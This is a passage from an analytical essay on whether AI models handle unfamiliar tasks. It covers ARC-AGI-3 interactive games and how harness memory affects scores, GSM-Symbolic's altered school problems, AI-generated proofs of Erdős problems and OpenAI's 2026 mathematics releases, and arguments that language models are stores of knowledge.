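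The foundation believes this has happened with both versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote the correct ARC colours, "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", in its reasoning, even though the prompt contained only digits and did not mention colours or ARC-AGI.

This shows that the model knew the format, which isn't very surprising, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019. It doesn't show that Google trained it on a huge number of imitations. But the possibility weakens a high score as evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because such training would give the model an enormous amount of experience and leave little new in each test puzzle.

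### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with 135 small games. The player sees a screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and otherwise explain only how to reply. The player has to find out what the keys do, what counts as winning and how to win. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

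The designers wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. To compare two games, they tried to write a single program that solved both, and judged the games too similar if that program was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but it solves the first level of one public game once in 355. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and share few mechanics with them.

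Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* therefore reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, although a typical person may not be able to. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

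The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. If the human needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, then at launch the level score was

min(1, h/a)².

A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%. Squaring discourages brute force, and the cap prevents a model from making up for a failed level by beating the human on another. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A model that completes only the first two levels, taking twice as many actions as the human, scores 25% on each and (1 + 2)/15 × 25% = 5% for the game.

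The rules have changed a little since the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026) gives the original human baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. In the April revision of the paper, the baseline is roughly the median of those who finished the level (the third-best of four or five, for example), and the cap on h/a is 1.15. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so a model that needed 100 actions where the human baseline was 10 would earn nothing.

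### Scores from March to November 2026

At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 0.37%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. In the revised paper, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%. The scoring formula gives very little credit for completing the early levels slowly, so a model can score this low and still complete some of them.

The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays along with the models' reasoning and found that a model sometimes mistook a new game for Tetris, Frogger or Pong instead of working out how it behaved. This resembles the errors on altered riddles, where models gave the answer to a more famous question.

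The scores then rose very quickly. The table gives the verified results on private games.

| Model | Published | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026, revised paper | Standard | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Standard | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

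Several later models score at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's results page lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November. If these models used the Provider Adapter harness, we should compare their scores with Astra's 99.9%, not its 62.7%.

Other recent models still score very low on the ARC-AGI-3 games, including some that do well on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.55%. The games take more than finding a rule in a fixed set of examples, because the player also has to choose which experiments to run and remember the results.

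### What each harness remembers

A player who learns on the first level that one key rotates a shape will need to know this on the fifth. A prompted model can use such a discovery later only if the harness puts it back into the prompt. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two ways of doing this:

- The Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep.
- The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older parts with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction.

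OpenAI examined the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness deleted its private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see at most its last 42 screens. As a result, the model kept having to work out the game again.

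When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using about a sixth as many output tokens. Both runs used the same model and games, so comparing them is more informative than comparing the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* does. That comparison is unreliable because Opus 5 earned its score on the harder private games.

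Astra's results support the same conclusion. The table's bottom row comes from TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and the other scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
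| None | – | 96.7 |

More reasoning helped a great deal with the Standard harness, presumably because Astra had to reconstruct its understanding of the game at each move, but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. The 96.7% with reasoning set to none is harder to explain. Astra may have worked things out in its visible replies, which would then have stayed in the conversation, or it may already have been so good at this sort of game that it had little to work out.

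#### Which score is fair?

ARC Prize originally wanted to test models without any special software, reasoning that a general intelligence wouldn't need help designed for a particular task. Ordinary people manage without such help, but they can also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. If a test deletes a player's thoughts after every move, the score depends on how well the player takes notes as well as how well it learns.

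Chollet has since made a sensible distinction between harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, which he rejects, and general settings available to every customer, which he accepts. He grants that comparisons between companies become less exact when each uses its own settings, and asks them to report the settings and the cost.

On this view, the 99.9% is good evidence of what Astra can do, because a general memory feature contains no instructions for playing an unfamiliar game. The Standard harness is better for measuring progress between models. TNW points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. The proper comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

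Some harnesses are built with particular games in mind. A team at Duke University developed one that lets a model run Python code to search its own history. On a variant of the game TR87, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The Decoder describes TR87 as the known game and BP35 as the unfamiliar one. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes these results as clear evidence that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

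The paper's account of the experiment doesn't quite support this. According to the paper, researchers built the harnesses for three other games and had no access to the rest of the public set at the time. Unless the team had seen something very like TR87, both games were new to the harness, which helped with only one of them. Two games are too few to show how well a harness generalises. But Opus 4.6 played TR87 almost as efficiently as a person once it had better access to its history, so its earlier score of zero wasn't due to an inability to read the screen or find the rules.

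Others have reported nearly perfect scores for Opus 5 with better software. According to TNW, it went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia, and the software project Strands Agents claims 99.95% with a general-purpose harness. Outsiders can't download the private games, so these results presumably come from the public ones, which are easier and can be studied in advance by developers. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

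### New ability or practice at the genre?

ARC Prize's analysis of Astra supports the view that the model learns new games. Astra wrote down how a game worked as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Claude Opus 5 had shown something similar on a smaller scale. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated tasks into algebra and came up with equations for reflections.

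The number of actions is the more persuasive part of this evidence, because a player that doesn't understand a game wastes moves. A model that keeps matching people's action counts on games it has never seen must be finding the rules quickly. It is unlikely to be recalling stored solutions, because the scoring games are private and ARC Prize guards them closely. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention policy would have exposed the private games.

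But a model could also have learned in training how to work out new games of this kind. Opus 5 is the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the company hasn't explained the gain. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have trained the model on similar games and rewarded exploration, planning and recovery from mistakes, without having seen the private set. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and wants to discount it, but it can't see what a developer trained on.

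Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, offers a partial check. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with conventional mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says training on the genre would produce this pattern.

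Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the conventional puzzle may be a poor test of novelty, and that a bad result on one odd game could be isolated. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite trailing far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had also made broader gains on Witness, but much smaller ones.

Kamradt is right about the odd game. The correct guess before the first move matters more, because the model couldn't have learned a rule from a game it hadn't started playing. It must have drawn on knowledge of how such games usually work. An experienced human player does the same, and we would call that skill rather than cheating. Witness therefore gives some reason to think that part of Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 came from familiarity with the genre. It is not direct evidence about Astra, whose scores are much higher.

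The two explanations are compatible. A model that has practised on thousands of varied games may well have learned to turn a new one into a compact set of rules, just as small transformers trained on enough different tasks learned to follow a general method. That is generalisation, since the model couldn't win a private game by recalling a stored answer. The ability may still be limited to games of this kind, and a score on another set of grid games can't show how far it extends.

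The scoring formula can't separate the two explanations either. It counts actions within a game but leaves out earlier practice, which Chollet's definition would count as experience. It also leaves out the cost of running the model. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved. Solving the games in as few actions as people is a remarkable result, but it doesn't show that Astra acquires skills as efficiently as they do. ARC Prize hasn't claimed that it does, and TNW quotes the organization as "not claiming that it is AGI".

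A better test would use tasks that developers haven't been able to prepare models for. Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation, but ARC Prize had released no official material about it when they wrote. In Epoch AI's simpler *Mystery Game Puzzles*, the model must find the best move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI keeps the game secret to prevent such preparation.

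## Altered textbook mathematics and open problems

François Chollet and ARC Prize tried to invent puzzles that developers couldn't prepare models for. Mathematicians can instead change a familiar problem or pick one that nobody has solved.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) builds on GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. The team turned 100 such questions into templates and filled each template with 50 combinations of names and numbers, producing 50 versions of the same test. A solver who knows the methods should do about equally well on every version.

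Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on a typical new version. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B but larger for small models such as Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3. Changing the names in a question lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one reason for the higher scores on the originals and conclude more broadly that models match patterns instead of reasoning formally.

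### How much of the drop was chance?

The researchers also treat the variation between versions as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. But each version has only 100 questions. If a solver has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. A solver whose ability never changed could therefore vary as much as these models did. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they wouldn't expect such variation from a pupil who understood the mathematics, but they report no tests of pupils, and one who makes occasional slips would show it too.

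Luck is a less likely explanation for 21 of the 25 models doing better on the original questions. If each model were equally likely to do better on either kind of question, 21 or more would do better on the originals about once in 2,200 trials. But the models all answered the same 100 original questions, so their results are not 25 independent tests. If the original numbers are slightly easier to work with, most models would do better on them without having memorised anything. The new numbers were kept close to the original range, so a large difference in difficulty is unlikely, but most of the drops were not large, so a smaller difference might explain them.

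They then made the questions longer. In one version of the phone problem, the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the call costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. Another version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the cost to $18. Accuracy fell with each extra clause, and faster than the researchers would expect if the number of steps grew steadily. But the first extra clause raises the number of operations from four to seven, and the researchers note that a clause doesn't always add exactly one step. Scores also varied more on the longer questions. Part of that increase follows from the formula above, which gives a standard deviation of 4 points at 80% accuracy and 5 points at 50%.

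Adding an irrelevant fact to the problems lowered every model's accuracy by more than chance can explain. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and even the reasoning model o1-preview declined significantly. Putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, without the irrelevant fact, mostly didn't help, although a few of the weaker models improved a great deal.

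School problems rarely include useless facts, so a solver has some reason to look for a use for each one. But a solver who thought about the question would not subtract the small kiwis, because they still count as kiwis. The mistake resembles the ones models made on altered riddles, where they supplied a trick that the text didn't call for. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results don't show how often current models make this mistake.

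### Problems with no published answer

By 2026, many mathematics tests with known answers had become too easy for the strongest models. OpenAI says it turned more to open problems because its existing benchmarks were saturated, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a project called First Proof, in which mathematicians contributed questions from their own research for which they had short, unposted proofs. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty expert referees judged the answers in a double-blind review. Answers to seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The systems can't have memorised proofs that had never been online, though their training data may well have included the techniques.

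A truly open problem has no known solution that could have leaked into the training data, but it can be hard to tell whether a problem is open. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the many hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he had missed.

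On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomial formulas can be run backwards. He said he had found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Ten more results followed on 1 August.

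#### The ten results of August

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers problems from sphere packing to quantum games, and says that an internal version of Astra produced the arguments. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated each proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that none of the ten formal proofs contains "sorry", the word a Lean user types to leave a gap in a proof. If the formal statements match what the mathematicians meant, these proofs are very strong evidence that the results are correct.

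Lean can't check whether an idea is new, and the announcement understated people's earlier progress. Willison (2026) quotes its claim that the problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". One of the ten results is a group (an algebraic structure that describes symmetries) that is non-sofic, meaning it can't be approximated by rearrangements of finite sets. According to Scientific American, two earlier papers by human mathematicians, one from 2019, had already made crucial progress towards this result. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told the magazine that these papers show people were not stuck. He believes OpenAI's mathematicians tried to give proper credit in the manuscript, and he blames the company's publicity. A later version of the announcement no longer mentions a decade without progress.

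Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the model's contribution "creative and at the same time elementary". The model added something that experts hadn't found, but it built on an approach they had recently introduced.

#### The 722 manuscripts of October

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI didn't publish those prompts.

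Computers have checked much less of this collection. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data. The day after the release, it withdrew three papers because of a sign error in one that affected the other two. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

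The collection includes claims about famous problems, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims when International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported on them. Some of the papers are barely readable. One mathematician said he would have thrown one paper away if he had received it as a journal editor, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A badly written proof can still be correct, but it is harder to check for errors and for borrowing from earlier work.

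OpenAI's most famous claim, from September, is that it has proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. A large group of agents worked on the proof for about 88 hours and formalised it in Lean in another 17. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for solving the problem, calls it "apparently" solved but still wants mathematicians to examine the proof, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, and a formal proof can't show where the ideas came from.

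### A fixed budget for Erdős problems

Companies decide which successes to announce, and often don't say how many problems they tried, what the attempts cost or how much people helped. Adamczewski and Bloom, who take this criticism from a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, designed a test for Epoch AI to avoid these faults. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and he considered especially interesting and difficult. A person who solved one could expect to publish the proof in a high-level journal.

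Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time and no human guidance. It had no internet connection, but it could run programs and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different set-up, and Astra solved three more conjectures. All attempts together cost over $220,000. In the table, a "graph" is a set of points with edges joining some of the pairs.

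| Problem | What it concerns | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if every subset of them has a different sum | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Whether a graph that is almost two-colourable can need infinitely many colours | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
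| 548 | How many edges force a graph to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How fast the number of edges can grow in a graph that avoids a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made another 172 complete attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none. Its successes therefore came from a few problems, two of which it solved every time.

Astra's score of 2 in 68 may understate its mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still run out of money while writing it in Lean. The written proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but its formal version took 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of that code proved a known theorem that the Lean library lacked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68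 conjectures by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release.

### What was new in one of the proofs

Problem 548 concerns trees, which are connected graphs without cycles, such as paths and stars. In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph on n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must contain every tree on k points, provided n is at least k. For k = 4, the threshold is n edges. No lower threshold would work for every n, because a collection of separate triangles has exactly n edges but contains no tree on four points.

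Mathematicians already knew an easy proof that twice as many edges are enough. The proof takes a graph with more than (k − 2)n edges and repeatedly removes any point with at most k − 2 neighbours. Some points must remain, because each removal lowers the edge count by no more than it lowers the threshold. Every remaining point has at least k − 1 neighbours, so we can build the tree one point at a time and always find an unused neighbour for the next point. Mathematicians had also proved the full conjecture for many special kinds of tree and graph.

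Astra's proof instead puts all n points in some order, v₁ to vₙ, and counts the cases in which an edge joins v₁ to a later point vⱼ. Suppose the graph has m edges. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orderings, and its number of neighbours gives the number of cases for each of them. Adding up the neighbours of all the points counts every edge twice, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!. An inductive argument then shows that

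2m(n − 1)! ≤ C(T) + (k − 2)n!,

where C(T) is the number of cases in which the first j points contain a copy of the tree T rooted at v₁. If the graph contains no copy of T, then C(T) is zero, and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges must therefore contain the tree.

Induction and counting the same thing in two ways are standard methods. The inequality seems to be new, as does the choice to track copies of the tree within the first j points of an ordering. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant, but warns that mathematicians have not yet properly digested any of the five solutions, so they may still find a precedent for this one.

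Problem 126 provides some evidence that Astra wasn't reproducing a stored proof. The problem concerns the primes that divide the sums of pairs of numbers in a set. For {1, 2, 4}, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Pál Turán had proved that for n numbers, the count of such primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a better bound. Astra's four successful attempts contained three apparently distinct proofs, which gave lower bounds that grow as n to the power of 1/8, 1/3 and 1/2. A model that had memorised a proof would more likely have given the same bound each time.

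### Gowers on counterexamples

In August, the Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers tried to work out what kinds of problem models can solve. He observes in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) that almost all of the models' most famous results were counterexamples, including those on unit distances, the Jacobian conjecture, non-sofic groups and a problem about coloured triangles. But he doubts that "counterexample" describes a special kind of problem.

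In logic, a counterexample proves that some object exists, but so do many results that nobody would call counterexamples. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. This can be restated as "there is a number N such that every odd number from N onwards is the sum of three primes", but the hard part was finding the three primes, not an interesting N. In 1981, Efim Gluskin proved a statement of almost the same logical form about pairs of geometric spaces that differ greatly. Mathematicians regard his result as an example because the hard part was constructing the spaces.

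Whether an example is also a counterexample depends on what people believed beforehand. In the problem about coloured triangles, we join every pair of points with a line in one of k colours and ask how many points force a triangle of a single colour. With two colours the answer is six, since with five points we can colour the sides of a pentagon red and its diagonals blue. OpenAI's model showed that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially with k. Many people had expected exponential growth, so for them this was a counterexample. Gowers had once worked on the problem and looked for the kind of construction that turned out to exist, so for him it was just an example.

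Erdős problem 74 shows that it can be hard to classify a result as a counterexample. The conjecture made a claim about every slowly growing function, and Epoch AI says that Astra disproved it with a counterexample, a function for which the claim fails. But to show that it fails, Astra had to prove that every graph satisfying a certain condition needs at most three colours, which most mathematicians would call a theorem.

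#### Wide knowledge, fast search and a missing "nose"

Gowers instead attributes the successes to models' wide knowledge of mathematics and to their speed, which lets them make many failed attempts. This fits the reactions of experts, who are often amazed at first and then realise that the approach wasn't very novel and that a suitable expert could have found it with a small hint. He had written in an earlier post, *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, that models were good at finding easy arguments that people had missed.

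These advantages are more useful for some methods of finding examples, such as running quickly through standard examples, choosing an object at random and showing that it probably works, or building one in stages so that each stage meets another requirement. Gowers thinks models may be weaker at methods that require judging whether an approach is making progress. For example, a mathematician may leave an object almost unspecified, start proving that it has the desired property, and use the difficulties to work out what the object should look like, or may try to prove the opposite and see where the proof fails.

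He calls this judgement a "nose" for progress, and it matters because the number of possible arguments grows quickly with the length of a proof. Suppose a proof needs 12 steps, with ten plausible options at each. Narrowing the options to two at each step reduces the number of possible sequences from 10¹² to 4,096. Gowers found that GPT-5.6 Pro often claimed to have reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after five such claims had led to no obvious progress. Models may not learn much of this judgement from published proofs, which leave out the failed attempts.

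His evidence is partly personal, and he thinks models may develop this instinct within a year or two. A proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him. That solution used a method very different from anything he had tried and greatly improved on the best earlier bounds. A clever-looking idea wouldn't be enough, because it may come from a paper he hasn't read. He suggests testing weaker models that have had limited access to the mathematical literature.

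Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture appeared three weeks after his post and fits his explanation less well than the earlier results do. The conjecture is a general statement about all graphs and trees, and many mathematicians had tried to prove it. Astra found the proof in one attempt that cost $363, while two other attempts failed. The proof may still be the kind of elementary argument that a fast solver can stumble upon, and experts will need more time to decide whether it is.

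### What an open problem tests

A model that solves an open problem can't have recalled the answer, but everything else about the task may be familiar. Graph theory and number theory have a huge literature in standard notation, and the model has read much of it. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Finding a four-step plan in Mystery Blocksworld is trivial by comparison, but unlike the Erdős problems, it tests whether a model can work with actions whose names it has never seen used that way.

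Some solutions apply a method in a new area. According to Quanta Magazine, the unit-distance result used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to that problem before, and within days mathematicians were using related techniques on other problems. This goes well beyond recalling a template. People also solve many problems by combining methods from distant fields, so it would be odd not to count this as generalisation.

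Epoch AI's test also supplies the problems, so it doesn't measure whether a model can ask the right question, which mathematicians often find harder than answering it. OpenAI's October collection might show this ability, because several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this.

We also hear far less about failures, since few people publish them. In *LLMs and Napkin Problems*, Mitra (2026) describes trying GPT-5.5, after the unit-distance result, on a couple of open problems from his own old papers on network algorithms, which it couldn't solve. OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried before announcing its ten results in August. It gave a rough total in October, and if each of the 372 families answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. Sutherland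 has asked the company to list the problems the model failed to solve, but it hasn't, so outsiders can't check whether they were harder or simply less like anything in the literature.

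## The argument that language models are stores of knowledge

GPT-6 Astra was trained on much of graph theory and number theory before it solved any of Erdős's problems, so a sceptic can say that it only combined pieces of each proof that were already in its training data. Several researchers have similarly argued that a language model is a store of human knowledge rather than a general intelligence. They disagree about what the store contains and what a prompt can retrieve from it.

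### What the store might contain

Facts are the simplest kind of knowledge a language model might store. A knowledge base is a database that lists facts in a fixed form, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested whether a language model could serve as one. They turned each fact into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and had the model rank about 21,000 words as ways to fill it. On general questions, Google's BERT-large ranked the right word in its top ten 57.1% of the time, with no extra training for the task. A knowledge base built from text by a specially trained system scored 63.5%. BERT-large did very badly on some relations, especially those where one subject can have several right answers.

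Petroni and colleagues conclude that models store many facts, but they don't claim that this is all models do. Their test can't show that a model had stored every fact it got right, because it could guess from an Italian name that someone was born in Italy.

A store could also hold procedures. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, Chollet compared a model in 2023 to a database of millions of small programs, each of which turns one piece of text into another. In the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite in the style of" select the program, and the poem and "Shakespeare" are its inputs. The programs aren't separate entries, so a prompt can land between two of them. People can therefore get more out of the model than was put in, though some of it will be wrong. Chollet also argues that a model that understood its instructions wouldn't react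 differently to "rewrite" and "rephrase", which ask for the same thing. He offers the database as one useful way, among several, to think about models.

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the Mystery Blocksworld tests, makes a stronger claim in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). He describes language models as "n-gram models on steroids" and GPT-3.5 as roughly a 3001-gram model, which predicts each word from the 3,000 before it. Such a model assembles a probable answer word by word instead of looking up a whole one, a process he calls "approximate retrieval". In his view, it can supply a lot of knowledge about planning, such as what each action does and requires, but can't turn that knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with each other. A model's wedding plan can still look good because the reader may never try to carry it out exactly as written.

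The comparison with n-grams applies to anything that reads 3,000 words and writes the next one, including a person. An actual table of 3,000-word sequences would be useless, since almost none of them occurs twice. A language model must therefore do something other than look up sequences, and the comparison doesn't explain what.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare models with libraries, markets and bureaucracies in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know while leaving out most of the detail, and a model does something similar with text. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a job application draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Unlike a library catalogue, a model can also reorganise what it summarises. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, calls models "not so much minds as a new form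 of information retrieval". He and Farrell argue in *AI as Social Technology* that seeing models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error.

Much of this is irrelevant to unfamiliar tasks, because a system could solve open problems without motives. But Farrell and colleagues also predict that models will be least accurate in rare or entirely new situations, because they are trained to match the probabilities of human text on average.

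Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, asked whether further training can take a model beyond what it learned from text prediction. They trained 90 models to follow instructions, starting from base models with 7 or 13 billion weights. These models' scores correlated significantly with those of the base models, which got worked examples in the prompt instead. On a group of tasks unlike those in the instruction training, the trained models solved none that the base models couldn't solve from examples.

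The researchers infer that the original training text limits both kinds of model. They say models can do more than recall, because they can extend existing patterns, but that they don't reach "truly novel inference steps". Their results suggest that instruction training added little. But they didn't examine the training text, so they rely on earlier work, such as the base-9 tests, to link their results to it. We would also expect a correlation if some tasks were harder than others for both models. The largest model they trained has 13 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

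### The argument in four steps

We can put the common argument in a form stronger than most of its supporters would accept:

1. Everything a model has to work with comes from its training text.
2. When it gets a prompt, it retrieves stored material and blends it.
3. This works only if the task is close to something in the store.
4. A prompted model therefore can't handle tasks unlike its training data, and any success shows that the data contained something similar.

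Kambhampati comes closest to accepting the whole argument. The claims Petroni and colleagues make depend on only part of it, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues would replace "retrieves" with "extrapolates from".

A model can use material from its prompt as well as from its training text. When GPT-4 solved puzzles in a reordered alphabet, for example, the prompt gave the new order. Training can also teach something other than knowledge about the world. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) studies models that first train on the output of simple algorithms instead of ordinary language. Some kinds of this data made the models much better at particular algorithmic tasks. The data contain no facts about people or places, so the models must have learned something more like a way of processing sequences.

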